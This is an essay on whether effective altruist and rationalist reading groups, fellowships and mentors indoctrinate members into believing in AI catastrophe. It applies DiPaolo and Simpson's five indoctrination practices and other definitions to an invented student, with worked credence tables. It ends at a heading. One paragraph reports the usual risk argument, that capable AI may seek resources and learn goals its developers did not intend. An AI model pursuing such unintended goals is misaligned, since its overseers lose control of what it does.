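# Indoctrination or Education: How Effective Altruist and Rationalist Communities Pass On Beliefs About AI Risk

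## The accusation and the communities it is aimed at

Effective altruism and the rationalist community are overlapping movements in which many people came to believe that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. They often reached that belief through a reading group, a short course, a few well-known texts or a mentor, and some critics object to the belief for that reason. In everyday conversation, the objection is "you only think AI may kill everyone because you joined that reading group". The standard reply is that one could equally say people only believe in evolution because they took biology.

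The philosophers DiPaolo and Simpson (2016), in *Indoctrination Anxiety and the Etiology of Belief*, call an objection of this form an etiological challenge (etiology is the study of causes). Every belief has a causal history, as they note in *The Origin of Belief*, a shorter essay for general readers. If having one were enough to discredit a belief, it would discredit belief in evolution as well as belief in AI risk, and the reply relies on this point. The objector therefore also needs a reason to think that this particular history is a bad one, and indoctrination would be such a reason.

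The objection became politically significant in September 2026, after several prominent figures in AI called for slower development and the Trump administration criticized effective altruism in response. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology". David Sacks, a Trump adviser, spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". In the same week a very different kind of critic, the philosopher Torres (2026), called the movement "a dangerous cult" in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*. Calling a movement an ideology or a cult implies something about how its members came to their beliefs, so the charge needs to be checked against how these communities actually teach.

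This criticism was rare in at least one earlier collection of arguments about AI risk. *Why They Disagree* (2025) lists two speakers who attribute existential fear of AI to fiction and culture and one who calls talk of doom a religion-like error, compared with six who argue that complacency and denial are holding safety back.

### Two movements and a belief

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good and act on them. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) traces it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. The movement grew in the 2010s through universities, philanthropy and online communities, with malaria prevention and farm-animal welfare among its main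 causes. According to Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, AI became a leading concern in 2016, when Open Philanthropy, the movement's main funder, made AI safety a priority area and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours named existential risk from AI the world's most pressing problem. The "bait-and-switch" in the title is the charge that people join to fight poverty and end up worrying about AI. These changes were announced publicly, which weakens the suggestion that they were hidden, but a first-year student who attends a talk on malaria nets has probably not read the announcements.

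The rationalist community formed around LessWrong, a forum that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky launched in 2009. Its members study how human reasoning goes wrong and try to reason better, with particular attention to probability. In 2000, Yudkowsky had founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies existential risk from AI. By 2024, the institute had concluded that further AI development would lead to human extinction by default. The rationalist and effective altruist movements share many members, though some people in each don't identify with the other.

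AI risk belief is the belief that advanced AI carries a substantial chance of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) sketch the usual argument for it in *What Is AI Safety?*. The first step is that AI systems will act more like agents as they become more capable, taking sequences of actions towards distant goals without human supervision. The second is that their goals will then probably conflict with human flourishing, partly because a system with almost any goal has a use for more resources. Supporters back up the second step with cases from reinforcement learning (training by reward) in which the developers specified the reward badly or the system learned a different goal from the one they intended. Many people accept the first step and reject the second.

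The belief has also spread well beyond the two movements. In May 2023 hundreds of AI experts, including the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A Politico poll that Nolan and Forlini cite found that 63% of Americans believed AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. By saying "only", the objector implies that without the reading group there would be no belief, but by 2026 a great many people held something like it without having attended one. This weakens the accusation without refuting it. Agreeing to "at least a moderate risk" on a questionnaire is much vaguer than a conviction that changes someone's career, and effective altruists helped to fund and shape the field of AI safety, so some of the public's worry may come from them.

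### Four channels

Some reading groups are very informal. The joe carlsmith heartthrob club at the University of California, Davis, named after a writer on AI and philosophy, meets for an hour every two weeks and spends the first half reading or rereading the text. Another student group, the UVic AI Club's *AI Ethics Reading Group*, devoted one session to readings against what it called the "AI doomer" belief. Students are still starting or restarting clubs that might host such groups. 34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (2026) opens at the first general meeting of a revived effective altruism club at the University of Pennsylvania.

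People use "fellowship" for two different arrangements. A student fellowship is a weekly discussion course, in practice a reading group with a fixed syllabus, and takes an hour or two a week. Columbia University Effective Altruism calls one eight-week programme both a fellowship and a reading group, and lets participants leave after the second week. A research fellowship is a paid placement in which the fellow works on a project under a mentor, and it can be full-time for a few months.

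Canonical texts are the works that members expect a newcomer to know. For rationalists, these include the Sequences, a long series of blog posts that Yudkowsky wrote between 2006 and 2009. For effective altruists, they include MacAskill's books and Ord's *The Precipice* (2020). The rationalist reading also includes fiction. In a 2013 survey of LessWrong users, a quarter had found the site through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. Other communities have expected reading too. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that where people draw the boundaries of any discipline affects what its researchers have to read.

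Mentorship is a continuing relationship in which an established person advises a newcomer on what to read, what to work on and whom to meet. Research fellowships include it in their programs. Elsewhere it develops from a conversation after a talk, which makes it the hardest channel for an outsider to study.

### An invented group

In an invented example, ten students meet once a week for eight weeks to discuss a set reading list. The facilitator's only qualification is having taken the same course last year. Discussion is open, and students do object. The last session is about careers in AI safety. Ruth, a second-year chemistry student, thought an AI catastrophe very unlikely when she joined, and she leaves believing that it is a real risk.

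A critic of these eight evenings will point out that the course convinced its facilitator, since students who found it unpersuasive presumably don't volunteer to run it, and that organisers who finish with careers advice want something from their students. A defender will reply that nobody stopped Ruth from arguing, and that plenty of university teaching assistants also took the course they teach not long ago.

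People who argue about a case like Ruth's tend to run three questions together:

- Is her belief true? The answer depends on AI systems and on what people do with them, and nothing about her eight evenings bears on it.
- Is she justified in believing it? In other words, does she have good enough reasons, given what she knows?
- Did the organisers teach acceptably? They may have given her reasons and room to weigh them, or they may have worked around her judgement.

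Whether a belief is true, whether the person holding it has good reasons for it, and whether it was taught fairly are separate questions. If Ruth went along with everything because she admired the facilitator, she may be right about AI and still have no good reason for her view. If the organisers mocked every objection, but she then spent two years working through the technical literature and its critics, her belief may now be justified. Even a scrupulously fair course can leave a lazy student with a belief she can't defend.

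It is harder to judge whether the belief is true because it is about a chance. Fifty more years without a catastrophe wouldn't show that the chance was small, just as surviving a round of Russian roulette doesn't show that the gun was empty. Since events may never settle the question cleanly, it matters a good deal whether believers have reasoned well.

### How an origin can count against a belief

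A belief can have a bad origin and still be true. *When and Why People Deem Explanations “Debunking”* gives the example of an imaginary virus that makes its hosts believe that sunlight is extremely dangerous. A host who learns that she has the virus now knows that she would fear sunlight even if it were harmless, so her fear is no longer a guide to the danger. Philosophers call this a debunking argument. It holds that a person should give up a belief when she discovers that some process would have produced it whether or not it was true. The host should therefore return to an open mind about sunlight rather than conclude that it is safe.

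This depends on the idea of reliability. A way of forming beliefs is reliable if it mostly yields true ones. Guessing by coin toss is uninformative, and some methods are worse. DiPaolo and Simpson call a method anti-reliable if it yields more false beliefs than true ones. In their example, a reader glimpses a headline saying that Hillary Clinton spent $2 billion on advertising in the first month of her campaign, and becomes 90% confident that it is true. She then learns that the headline came from *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper. Most of what *The Onion* prints is false, so she should now think the claim is probably false rather than merely disregard the headline.

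Suppose Ruth started out thinking there was a 50% chance that the risk from AI is substantial, and her only evidence is her own change of mind and the record of groups like hers.

| How often such groups convince a member when the danger is real | How often when it isn't | Where Ruth's confidence should end up |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | about 67% |
| 60% | 60% | 50%, where she began |
| 30% | 60% | about 33% |

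Each result is her starting odds multiplied by the ratio of the first two columns. In the top row, even odds become two to one. The middle row is the virus case, and the bottom row is the *Onion* case.

The figures are made up, and nobody could collect real ones, because that would mean comparing a world with dangerous AI to the same world without it. Ruth also has more to go on than a bare record, since she has read the arguments and can check them herself, but that doesn't settle the question.

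She would be checking them with a judgement that the group helped to form. Philosophers use the term "higher-order evidence" for evidence about how well someone has reasoned, as opposed to evidence about the subject itself. In the standard example, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence*, a pilot in a small unpressurised plane is working out whether she has enough fuel when she realises that she is high enough for thin air to be clouding her mind. She has learned nothing about the fuel, but she has a reason to trust her answer less. Redoing the sum won't help much, since she would be doing it with the same clouded mind. *Recent Work on Higher-Order Evidence* gives the example of a detective who knows that the butler is a friend and that friendship inclines the detective to think the butler innocent. This example is closer to Ruth's position if she has made friends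 in the group who all believe the same thing.

Many epistemologists think that higher-order evidence should change what a person believes about the subject itself. If they are right, Ruth needs a check that doesn't depend on the judgement in question, such as the opinion of competent people who learned about AI elsewhere. The check may support her view. If she finds that the group considered the best objections fairly, that is also higher-order evidence, and it should reassure her.

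This helps with the reply about biology. The school someone happened to attend is what Vavova's *Irrelevant Influences* calls an irrelevant influence, because it has no bearing on whether her beliefs are true. But a biology course causes belief in evolution by showing students evidence for it, such as fossils and comparisons of DNA. The parallel defends Ruth to the extent that her group also gave her evidence, and there the two cases differ somewhat. Nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, so more of her conviction rests on how she weighs a chain of arguments, and a like-minded group can most easily sway that sort of judgement. Pointing out that universities teach this way too doesn't help much, because DiPaolo and Simpson themselves think that a graduate student among like-minded scholars with unusual shared views shows some of the marks of indoctrination.

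Defenders sometimes direct the same kind of challenge at doubters. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) likens doubt about AI risk to doubt about evolution, and suggests that people who already doubt one domain of science are more likely to doubt this one. Even if that were true, it would, like the accusation of indoctrination, only concern where a belief comes from, and the doubters' arguments would still need answering.

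Two rounds of searching, the second a brief one in December 2026, found no published work that applies the philosophy of indoctrination directly to beliefs about AI risk, though a small literature can be easy to miss. The closest work is sociological. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises a 2024 ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who found close-knit networks, shared jargon and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation in the AI safety community, and who saw a risk of intellectual monoculture. Those findings are relevant to the charge of indoctrination, but Ahmed and colleagues did not set out to test the community against a definition of it. DiPaolo and Simpson were writing about religion, politics and upbringing. Any verdict below that applies their theory, or another philosopher's, to AI risk programmes therefore rests on a new application, which those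 philosophers have not endorsed.

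## DiPaolo and Simpson's account of indoctrination

DiPaolo and Simpson begin their paper with Ernest, an invented minister in New York in the 1880s. A radical aunt once interested him in progressive ideas about the sexes, but he lost interest after his seminary teachers chastised him. He now preaches that votes for women would subvert God's plan. His aunt tries to reason with him, gives up, and tells him that he opposes women's suffrage only because of his upbringing. If Ernest admits that she is right, should he become less confident in his view of women's suffrage?

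### The view they oppose

Most of the philosophers whom DiPaolo and Simpson discuss thought that a remark like the aunt's does not itself give Ernest a reason to reconsider. On their view, it can remind him of something else that he should have been considering anyway, and that gives him the reason. DiPaolo and Simpson call this treating the challenge as an "indirect pointer".

When someone tells Ruth (the chemistry student from the invented eight-week group) that she only fears AI because of her reading group, some think the speaker is reminding her that many informed people don't fear it. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen noticed that he accepted a certain distinction in the philosophy of language because he had studied at Oxford, and that he would probably have rejected it had he gone to Harvard. Roger White replied that Cohen should worry because very able, well-informed philosophers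 disagree with him, and that how he came by his view is beside the point. *Contingency Anxiety and the Epistemology of Disagreement* (Mogensen 2016) defends the same position and extends it to cases in which nobody actually disagrees, since the dissenters may be missing only by accident.

Others think the challenge concerns a person's own standards of reasoning. Elga (2008), in *Lucky to be rational*, imagines a scholar who tosses a coin to choose between Oxford and Harvard, and describes two ways the choice could affect his views. In the first, both universities teach the same standards, but students at each are too easily impressed by the local experts. A scholar who learns this should become less confident, because he has probably accepted arguments that are defective by his own standards. Elga jokes that the American Philosophical Association should warn new students, as pilots are warned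 about thin air, that "The effect of graduate school masks itself." In the second, the universities teach different standards and the students apply them perfectly. Elga thinks this scholar has no special reason for doubt. He may find it unsettling that a coin decided how he reasons, but anyone might be coherent and still wrong, and the coin only makes that old sceptical worry more vivid.

Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, reaches a similar conclusion from the premise that some bodies of evidence allow more than one rational response. She compares two rules that ask a person to set aside her own reasoning on a question and estimate how well she would probably do if she reasoned about it. The first requires her to lower her confidence if she would quite likely form an irrational belief, the second if she would quite likely form a false one. Schoenfield rejects the second rule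 as too demanding. She imagines a perfectly rational man who thinks alone in a cave, free of social influence, about a question on which the evidence allows either answer. Once he sets aside his reasons, he has no grounds to expect that he will pick the true answer, so the second rule would forbid him to believe either. Under the first rule alone, a person can often keep a belief that another community would have taught her to reject. If the evidence about AI allows a range of reasonable estimates, Ruth needn't be much troubled to learn that a different group would have left her with a different one.

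DiPaolo and Simpson agree that etiological challenges often work as pointers, but they give three reasons for thinking that they do more than that. First, it is plausible on its face that learning where a belief came from matters in its own right, which is a reason to look for a theory that explains how. Second, they believe they have such a theory. They call this their most important reason, though it can persuade only readers who accept the theory. Third, they argue that the pointer view leads people into an unhelpful inquiry. If Ernest hears his aunt's remark as a reminder about disagreement, he will count his opponents and weigh their credentials. He thinks he has already done this, and his commitments incline him to rate his opponents lower. If he instead asks what his teachers did when he took an interest in progressive ideas, he may learn something new.

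The argument about inquiry is the most persuasive of these, but Elga could accept much of it, because a person who discovers that her teachers punished doubt has evidence that she fell short of her own standards. The two accounts differ when a group changes a person's standards. Suppose Ruth used to judge technological scares by how earlier scares had turned out, and the course taught her to judge them by working through how the technology could fail. Her belief about AI meets her new standard, so Elga would let her keep it. DiPaolo and Simpson would want to know how the group got her to adopt that standard.

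### Indoctrination anxiety and the five practices

DiPaolo and Simpson think that an etiological challenge can raise the suspicion that someone has manipulated the believer, bypassing her critical judgement in a way she can no longer easily detect. They call the unease of suspecting that one's beliefs came from systematic inculcation of a doctrine "indoctrination anxiety". It is narrower than what Mogensen calls "contingency anxiety", the unease of holding a belief because of some arbitrary fact about one's background. Ruth may feel contingency anxiety if she remembers that she joined the reading group only because chess club met on the wrong night. If she finds a handbook with instructions for facilitators on talking members out of their doubts, she has grounds for indoctrination anxiety.

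DiPaolo and Simpson describe indoctrination mainly by its methods, whereas some rival definitions are based on the teacher's aims or the resulting state of mind. They tentatively suggest five methods that tend to produce something like absolute and inflexible acceptance. The examples below add details to the invented group to show what each method would look like there.

- Deterrence: teachers discourage students, openly or tacitly, from asking critical questions about the belief or entertaining reasons to doubt it. Ruth's group allows objections, so it has no open deterrence. A tacit form would be a facilitator who answers every hard question with "we'll get to that in week six" and then, in week six, doesn't.
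- Allegiance-building: teachers encourage students to think of continued belief as a matter of loyalty to the group. Going for a drink after the session isn't enough. It would be allegiance-building if the facilitator spoke of a former member who now doubts the risk as someone who had let the others down.
- Credibility-prejudicing: teachers encourage students to give believers more credit than they have earned and opponents less. The facilitator might say that machine-learning researchers who dismiss the risk only do so because AI companies pay them. This remark is itself an etiological challenge, and DiPaolo and Simpson point out that teachers can use such challenges about absent third parties to tarnish them. They also count isolation as a means of credibility-prejudicing, so a reading list on which no competent critic appears would be relevant.
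- Affective-conditioning: teachers train students to associate acceptance with feelings such as pride and joy, and rejection with fear or shame. When Ruth says that she may leave chemistry for AI safety, the room might applaud, and then go quiet when another student says that he is still unconvinced.
- Repetition: teachers endorse the belief far more often than ordinary teaching requires. A course on AI risk will naturally mention AI risk every week. It would be repetition in this sense if five sessions in a row ended with the same conclusion and no new argument for it.

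Affective-conditioning attaches fear to giving up a belief. Much of the reading on AI risk is frightening, but a student who is afraid after reading about extinction fears what the belief describes, as anyone who takes a danger seriously may. If Ruth dreads what her friends will think if she changes her mind, her fear is much closer to what DiPaolo and Simpson mean.

People can hold a probability as inflexibly as a creed. Members of these programmes often state their beliefs as probabilities, so "absolute and inflexible acceptance" may also seem too lenient a test for the programmes. Someone who says "40%" has not accepted anything absolutely, but she is still inflexible if no argument or experiment would ever change her number.

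### Degrees, intentions and mixed cases

A programme can indoctrinate without using all five practices, and DiPaolo and Simpson set no threshold. The more strongly the practices are present, the more fitting the word "indoctrination" becomes. In their clearest case, a strict religious community educates a child and cuts the child off from outside information. The graduate student among like-minded scholars is a mixed case, where some of the practices are present to some extent and give the charge of indoctrination some support. DiPaolo and Simpson do not settle the case, and they say that whether a particular place indoctrinates is a complex and contestable question.

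Ruth's group belongs with the graduate school. The group's open discussion counts against deterrence, while the peer facilitator and the careers session could encourage allegiance-building. To say more, we would need to know what happened in the group's meetings.

These practices can come from a programme's structure as well as from the aims of the people who run it, so nobody has to intend them. If organisers always recruit facilitators from last year's most enthusiastic members, the facilitators may spend little time on objections simply because they have never found them convincing. The organisers' sincerity is therefore a poor defence, and a critic doesn't need to show that anyone intended to indoctrinate.

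DiPaolo and Simpson also exclude some things that might look like indoctrination. A father who sternly tells a toddler not to touch the stove gives her no reasons and may want to frighten her a little, but he isn't indoctrinating her, because she can't yet follow the reasons and the order doesn't stop her from learning to reason later. Indoctrination unnecessarily bypasses or stunts a capacity for rational thought. University students have that capacity, so organisers don't have the father's excuse. It is also generally acceptable to rely on what other people say. Ruth can believe a researcher's report of an experiment without being indoctrinated, just as she believes her chemistry lecturer about experiments she will never run.

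### Why indoctrination should lower confidence

Suppose a person concludes that her teachers did indoctrinate her. Her belief might still be true, so why should she doubt it?

In their version for general readers, DiPaolo and Simpson begin with Catholics who think that a school is indoctrinating children into Catholicism. These Catholics will think that the children are being taught the truth, but that children indoctrinated elsewhere into Islam, atheism and so on are being taught falsehoods. Muslims and atheists can reason the same way about their own views. So people of every creed should agree that indoctrination mostly spreads false beliefs. It is irrational to assume that one was lucky enough to get a true belief from a method that usually produces false ones. A person who learns that she was indoctrinated should therefore become less confident in what she was taught, and the less reliable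 she thinks the method is, the more her confidence should fall.

DiPaolo and Simpson claim that indoctrination is anti-reliable in the actual world, though they accept that harmless indoctrination is possible. They also doubt that indoctrination is as bad a source as *The Onion*, the satirical newspaper in their example.

The argument from rival creeds shows somewhat less than it seems to. Suppose ten incompatible creeds have equal numbers of indoctrinated followers. At most one creed is true, so at least nine in ten followers believe something false. But the proportion would be the same if teachers had assigned the creeds by lottery, which has no bias towards falsehood. A follower who learns that her creed was assigned by lottery should return to the confidence she would have had in it if she had never been taught it, perhaps one chance in ten, but she has no reason to go lower.

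To push her confidence lower, DiPaolo and Simpson would need to show that people indoctrinate others into false beliefs more readily than into true ones. They come close to saying this when they describe indoctrination as geared towards making people believe what they would otherwise reject. The claim is reasonable, since people with good evidence have less need to manipulate others, but it doesn't always hold, because impatience sometimes leads them to do so anyway.

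### Whether the argument carries over to AI risk

The argument relies on comprehensive belief systems that contradict one another. Belief in AI risk concerns a single claim and comes in degrees. One course might leave its students thinking there is a 5% chance of catastrophe, and another 40%. These students disagree, but not in the way that Catholics and atheists do, and there are not many rival doctrines to count. Even if most creeds that spread through indoctrination are false, that is little evidence of how often an eight-week course on a technical subject misleads people.

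A critic could answer that newcomers to effective altruism or the rationalist community rarely pick up the belief about AI risk alone. They may also pick up views about how to do good, how to reason and whom to trust, and together these look more like a comprehensive belief system. This reply is fair when a programme passes on all of these views, but it is much weaker when applied to a short course whose members disagree about everything else.

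The critic could instead compare AI risk programmes with groups that have predicted the end of the world, which have a dismal record. But nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so a list of past predictions could only contain failures. These groups also usually named a date, and a claim that there is a substantial chance of catastrophe is much harder to refute than a dated prediction.

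Defenders will add that Ruth is an adult who chose to sign up. She could already reason when she arrived, she could leave whenever she liked, and she went home afterwards to a university full of people who had never heard of the course. Her situation is therefore very different from an isolated child's. DiPaolo and Simpson think indoctrination can harm adults as well as children, but they would expect less of it where people can leave.

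Schoenfield's work complicates this defence. She is less confident that people can safely keep beliefs from graduate school than beliefs from childhood. Childhood beliefs helped to shape the rest of a person's outlook, so they probably fit with it. An adult who meets a new community already has standards of reasoning, and those standards may have supported a different answer from the one the community led her to. Ruth came to the group with views about evidence formed over years, partly in chemistry labs. If eight evenings brought her to a conclusion that those views don't support, she has a reason for concern that a lifelong believer lacks. She could still have reasoned badly, even though her freedom to leave shows that nobody forced her.

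So the anti-reliability argument transfers poorly to the AI case. DiPaolo and Simpson argue in a footnote that even if indoctrination were merely unreliable, a person who learned that it had produced her belief would still have to revise the belief, only by less. This fallback suits the AI case better because it doesn't depend on a count of false creeds. A critic then needs to show only that a programme would have convinced its members more or less regardless of the facts.

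Another reason to prefer it is that a person who thinks her own judgement tends to go wrong can't just reverse her conclusions. A reader can treat *The Onion* as evidence against whatever it prints because she doesn't use the paper's judgement to assess it. But if she reverses a conclusion of her own, she relies on the same judgement she distrusts, so she has reason to reverse the new conclusion too. According to a summary of Egan and Elga's *I can't believe I'm stupid* (2005), the only stable response to learning that one's faculties are anti-reliable is to suspend judgement, whereas learning that they are unreliable calls for a weaker belief. Since the charge against Ruth's group is partly that it shaped her judgement, even a very bad report about the group would not entitle her to conclude that AI is safe.

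### A worked example

Some invented numbers illustrate the fallback. A credence is a degree of confidence between 0 and 1. Suppose that after the course, Ruth's credence that AI risk is substantial is 0.40. Her independent credence, which she would have if she set aside everything the course did to persuade her, is 0.10. Both numbers are different from her estimate of the risk itself.

When her confidence rises from 0.10 to 0.40, her odds rise sixfold, from one to nine to two to three. This rise is therefore warranted only if the course is six times as likely to produce it when the claim is true as when it is false. A course would meet this standard if it raised the confidence of 60 in 100 students by that much in a world where the danger is real, and 10 in 100 in a world where it isn't.

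| How many times likelier the course is to produce the rise if the claim is true | The credence Ruth should end with |
|---|---|
| 6 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | about 0.05 |

Ruth returns to 0.10 if the ratio is 1, which is the case of mere unreliability. If the ratio is 0.5, the anti-reliable case, she ends up below 0.10.

The row for a ratio of 3 is easy to overlook in arguments about indoctrination. In that case the course is informative, so Ruth is right to be more worried than she was, but she has moved to 0.40 when the course only justifies 0.25. An honest and useful course could make its students overconfident in this way if their enjoyment of it slightly influenced what they believed.

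The ratio needed to justify a credence of 0.40 depends heavily on Ruth's independent credence. If that is 0.30, because she already knew that many prominent researchers were worried, a ratio of about 1.6 is enough. A critic and a defender who seem to disagree about teaching methods may therefore actually disagree about what a sensible person would think before being taught.

### Arguments that students can check

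The table considers only the students who enter the course and the believers who leave it. But the course also gave Ruth arguments, and these count separately to the extent that she can check them herself. A geometry proof is equally valid whoever presents it. If the facilitator describes an experiment in which a system learned a different goal from the one its developers intended, Ruth can read the report, examine the method and check whether others got the same result. Her findings are evidence about AI, whatever the facilitator's motives were.

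Suppose that the course's power to persuade is no evidence for the claim (a likelihood ratio of 1), but that Ruth checks one of its arguments and judges the evidence in it to be three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. She is then entitled to a credence of 0.25. If that argument is what convinced her, she mustn't also count being convinced as evidence, because she would be counting the same evidence twice.

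Checking an argument doesn't show her what the organisers left out. If the syllabus omitted an objection that is twice as likely to be available when the claim is false as when it is true, the combined ratio falls from 3 to 1.5 and her credence should be about 0.14. The reading list could mislead her even if every argument on it were sound. She therefore has to look for the best replies as well as check what the facilitator gave her.

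How far she should trust her own checking depends on how much weight she gives to the higher-order evidence that the group shaped her judgement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt*, it isn't immediately clear how much such evidence should count against evidence about the subject itself, and in some cases it clearly shouldn't outweigh it. Most doubts about the group shouldn't shake her confidence in a mathematical step that she can verify line by line, but they give her much more reason to question her sense that a long chain of "probably"s adds up to something alarming.

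### Finding out whether one was indoctrinated

A worrying discovery about the origin of a belief can give a person good reason to look into that origin without giving her good reason to abandon the belief. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, calls such situations gray cases. Many people who came to believe in AI risk through a course are probably in one.

DiPaolo and Simpson advise treating the matter as an empirical question about one's education and looking for signs of the five practices. They put little trust in introspection, because the most effective indoctrination leaves little evidence that it happened. A person who searches her memory and finds nothing suspicious has therefore learned little. They suggest asking friends, family and teachers what they remember, going back to the place where one studied to see how it works, and comparing one's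 education with those of people from other communities. If a person has never lived apart from the group whose beliefs she shares, they recommend some time away from it. Their example is the philosopher Allen Buchanan, who grew up in a racist community and began to see through what it had taught him after he moved away at eighteen.

Ruth could do most of this in a few weeks. She could ask her flatmate whether she had started to talk differently about people who disagree with her. She could also ask the students who dropped out after the third session, who might remember an exchange she has forgotten and have less reason to remember it kindly. She could sit in on this year's group and watch what happens when somebody objects. She could then ask a friend on a climate policy course how the tutor there treats dissent, and compare the two.

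DiPaolo and Simpson think that a belief is easier to reevaluate when it comes from a small community than from a whole society, because the believer can spend time in circles where it isn't the norm. Belief in AI risk is less of a minority view than it was, but Ruth could easily find a department where people don't share it. If her confidence fell after a summer there, she would still have to ask why, because the five practices can produce doubt as well as belief. New colleagues can reward doubt and mock worry as effectively as a reading group can do the reverse. She should return with a clearer view of how her original group behaved, along with any arguments she hadn't heard before.

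DiPaolo and Simpson claim only that these steps can reveal reasons for revision that would otherwise stay hidden, and none of the steps guarantees the right answer.

DiPaolo and Simpson argue that this kind of investigation need not lead to general scepticism. Nobody can inspect the whole of her education, so anyone who had to clear each belief of suspicion before holding it would believe nothing. But we have countless everyday beliefs that we have no reason to trace to indoctrination. They also distinguish lacking an independent reason to trust our judgement, which the sceptic says is our situation and which may be true of everybody about almost everything, from having an independent reason to distrust it on a particular subject, as someone who finds evidence of indoctrination does. Only the second calls for revision, and here they largely follow Vavova's *Irrelevant Influences*. Ruth therefore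 doesn't have to prove that her education was sound before she may worry about AI. Someone who wants her to worry less on account of the reading group has to point to something that the group did.

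## Other definitions and the verdicts they give

Philosophers of education have argued since the 1960s about what indoctrination is, and what a critic would have to find in Ruth's group depends on the definition. DiPaolo and Simpson's five practices are mostly methods, but definitions based on the content of the lessons, the teacher's intentions or the student's resulting state of mind can lead to different verdicts on the same eight evenings.

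To apply their definitions, we need a few more details about the group. Suppose Ruth's reading list includes two capable critics of the argument for AI risk. Suppose also that Ruth is now convinced by the argument but still reads critics with interest, and once lowered her estimate of the risk because of one of them.

### What the group teaches

According to content theories, indoctrination is the teaching of an ideology or doctrine. Beddor (2023) notes in *What Is Indoctrination?* that this explains why a geometry teacher who proves Pythagoras's theorem to a class isn't indoctrinating anyone. Ranalli, in *Indoctrination*, gives a reason to object to teaching ideologies. They often give fixed answers to questions on which reasonable people disagree, so a teacher who presents an ideology as simply correct misleads students about the state of the debate.

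Beddor's counterexample is a Darwinist re-education centre. Inmates recite *The Origin of Species* every day, loudspeakers play *The Descent of Man* every night, and anyone who raises a doubt has to scrub the latrines. After two years the inmates leave as fervent believers in evolution. This is plainly indoctrination, although what they believe is good science. So a reading group could be indoctrinating its members even if its subject is scientific.

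It is debatable whether belief in AI risk is a doctrine. Raimondi (2021), in *An Epistemological Account of Indoctrination*, reports that Gregory and Woods described doctrines as beliefs that commit people to a way of life and that followers treat as universal truths nothing can count against. The careers session in Ruth's group fits the first part of that description, but someone who lowers their estimate of the risk after reading a good article is letting something count against the belief. Flew thought that even French lessons could indoctrinate if they were part of something wider and more ideological. A critic might therefore accept that the claim about AI is technical but object to the views about doing good that come with it.

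Wilson's version is easier to apply. As Casement (1983) explains in *Another Look At Indoctrination*, Wilson thought that teachers indoctrinate when they teach uncertain beliefs as if they were certain. He called a belief uncertain if a sane and sensible person who knew the relevant facts and arguments might still reject it. Belief in AI risk is uncertain in this sense, since well-informed researchers disagree about it. Ruth's group therefore passes if it presents the danger as an open question. A critic using a cruder content theory could reach a verdict without knowing anything about how the group taught, which is a good reason to prefer Wilson's.

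### What the organisers want

J. P. White defined indoctrination by its aim of getting the pupil to believe something in such a way that nothing will shake the belief. The best argument for this definition concerns children. Teachers drill pupils in the multiplication tables by methods that would look sinister in a politics lesson, and parents teach small children that stealing is wrong long before the children can discuss property. Casement reports R. M. Hare's explanation that such parents usually aren't indoctrinating anyone because they intend the child to think critically about these beliefs when she is older.

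Beddor replies with the example of Mark, a fervent Marxist who teaches political philosophy and sincerely tries not to push his views. But Mark still glosses over the problems with Marxism and subtly mocks students who criticise it. His students could end up as dogmatic as if he had meant to indoctrinate them. White's defenders might say that Mark unconsciously intends to indoctrinate, but Raimondi objects that nobody could then tell whether any teacher was indoctrinating.

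On White's definition, Ruth's group doesn't indoctrinate if its organisers are sincere. They may hope that she will work on AI safety without wanting her belief to be unshakeable, since an unshakeable belief would make her a poor researcher. Snook's definition is a little stricter because it also counts results that a teacher doesn't want but foresees as likely. If the organisers noticed that last year's members had stopped listening to critics and ran the course again unchanged, Snook could say that they were indoctrinating, even if they regretted the result.

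White later argued that the relevant intention usually belongs to people with much more authority than the classroom teacher. According to Dahlbeck (2021), in *Spinoza on the teaching of doctrines*, White thinks the people who design a system of teaching may want to prevent reflection, and that the individual teacher can be as much their victim as the students are. A critic who followed White would therefore look less at Ruth's facilitator than at whoever chose the reading list.

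### Groups that argue

According to method theories, the fault lies in how the teacher teaches. In the version Ranalli finds most promising, teachers indoctrinate when they get students to believe something without enabling them to evaluate it rationally. This captures much of what seems wrong with indoctrination, since it is disrespectful to bypass the judgement of people who can use it. Ruth's group does well on this test because its members read arguments and raise objections.

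Callan and Arena, in a 2009 essay that Ranalli quotes, show why this test is too easy to pass. They observe that even "the most flagrant indoctrinators will frequently appeal to chains of reasoning". Religious and political indoctrinators commonly teach standard arguments meant to show where heretics went wrong. Callan and Arena add that some victims enter the setting voluntarily. Effective altruists and rationalists accused of indoctrination would naturally answer that they argue all the time and that nobody made them come, but if Callan and Arena are right, neither answer is enough to rebut the charge.

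Imagine that Ruth's facilitator hands out ten common objections to AI risk with a prepared answer to each. The students practise the answers and can soon out-argue their flatmates. They have done a lot of reasoning but never had to ask whether any of the objections succeeds. In another version of the session, half the students have to defend a critic's position, and the facilitator admits at the end that she can't answer one of their points. Both sessions would look like lively debate to a visitor. To tell them apart, the visitor would have to find out whether an objection had ever changed anyone's mind in the group.

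Callan and Arena's observation means that the amount of argument in a group is poor evidence that the group isn't indoctrinating people. It doesn't make argument suspicious in itself. Biology lecturers, for example, rightly teach rebuttals to creationism.

### Closed minds

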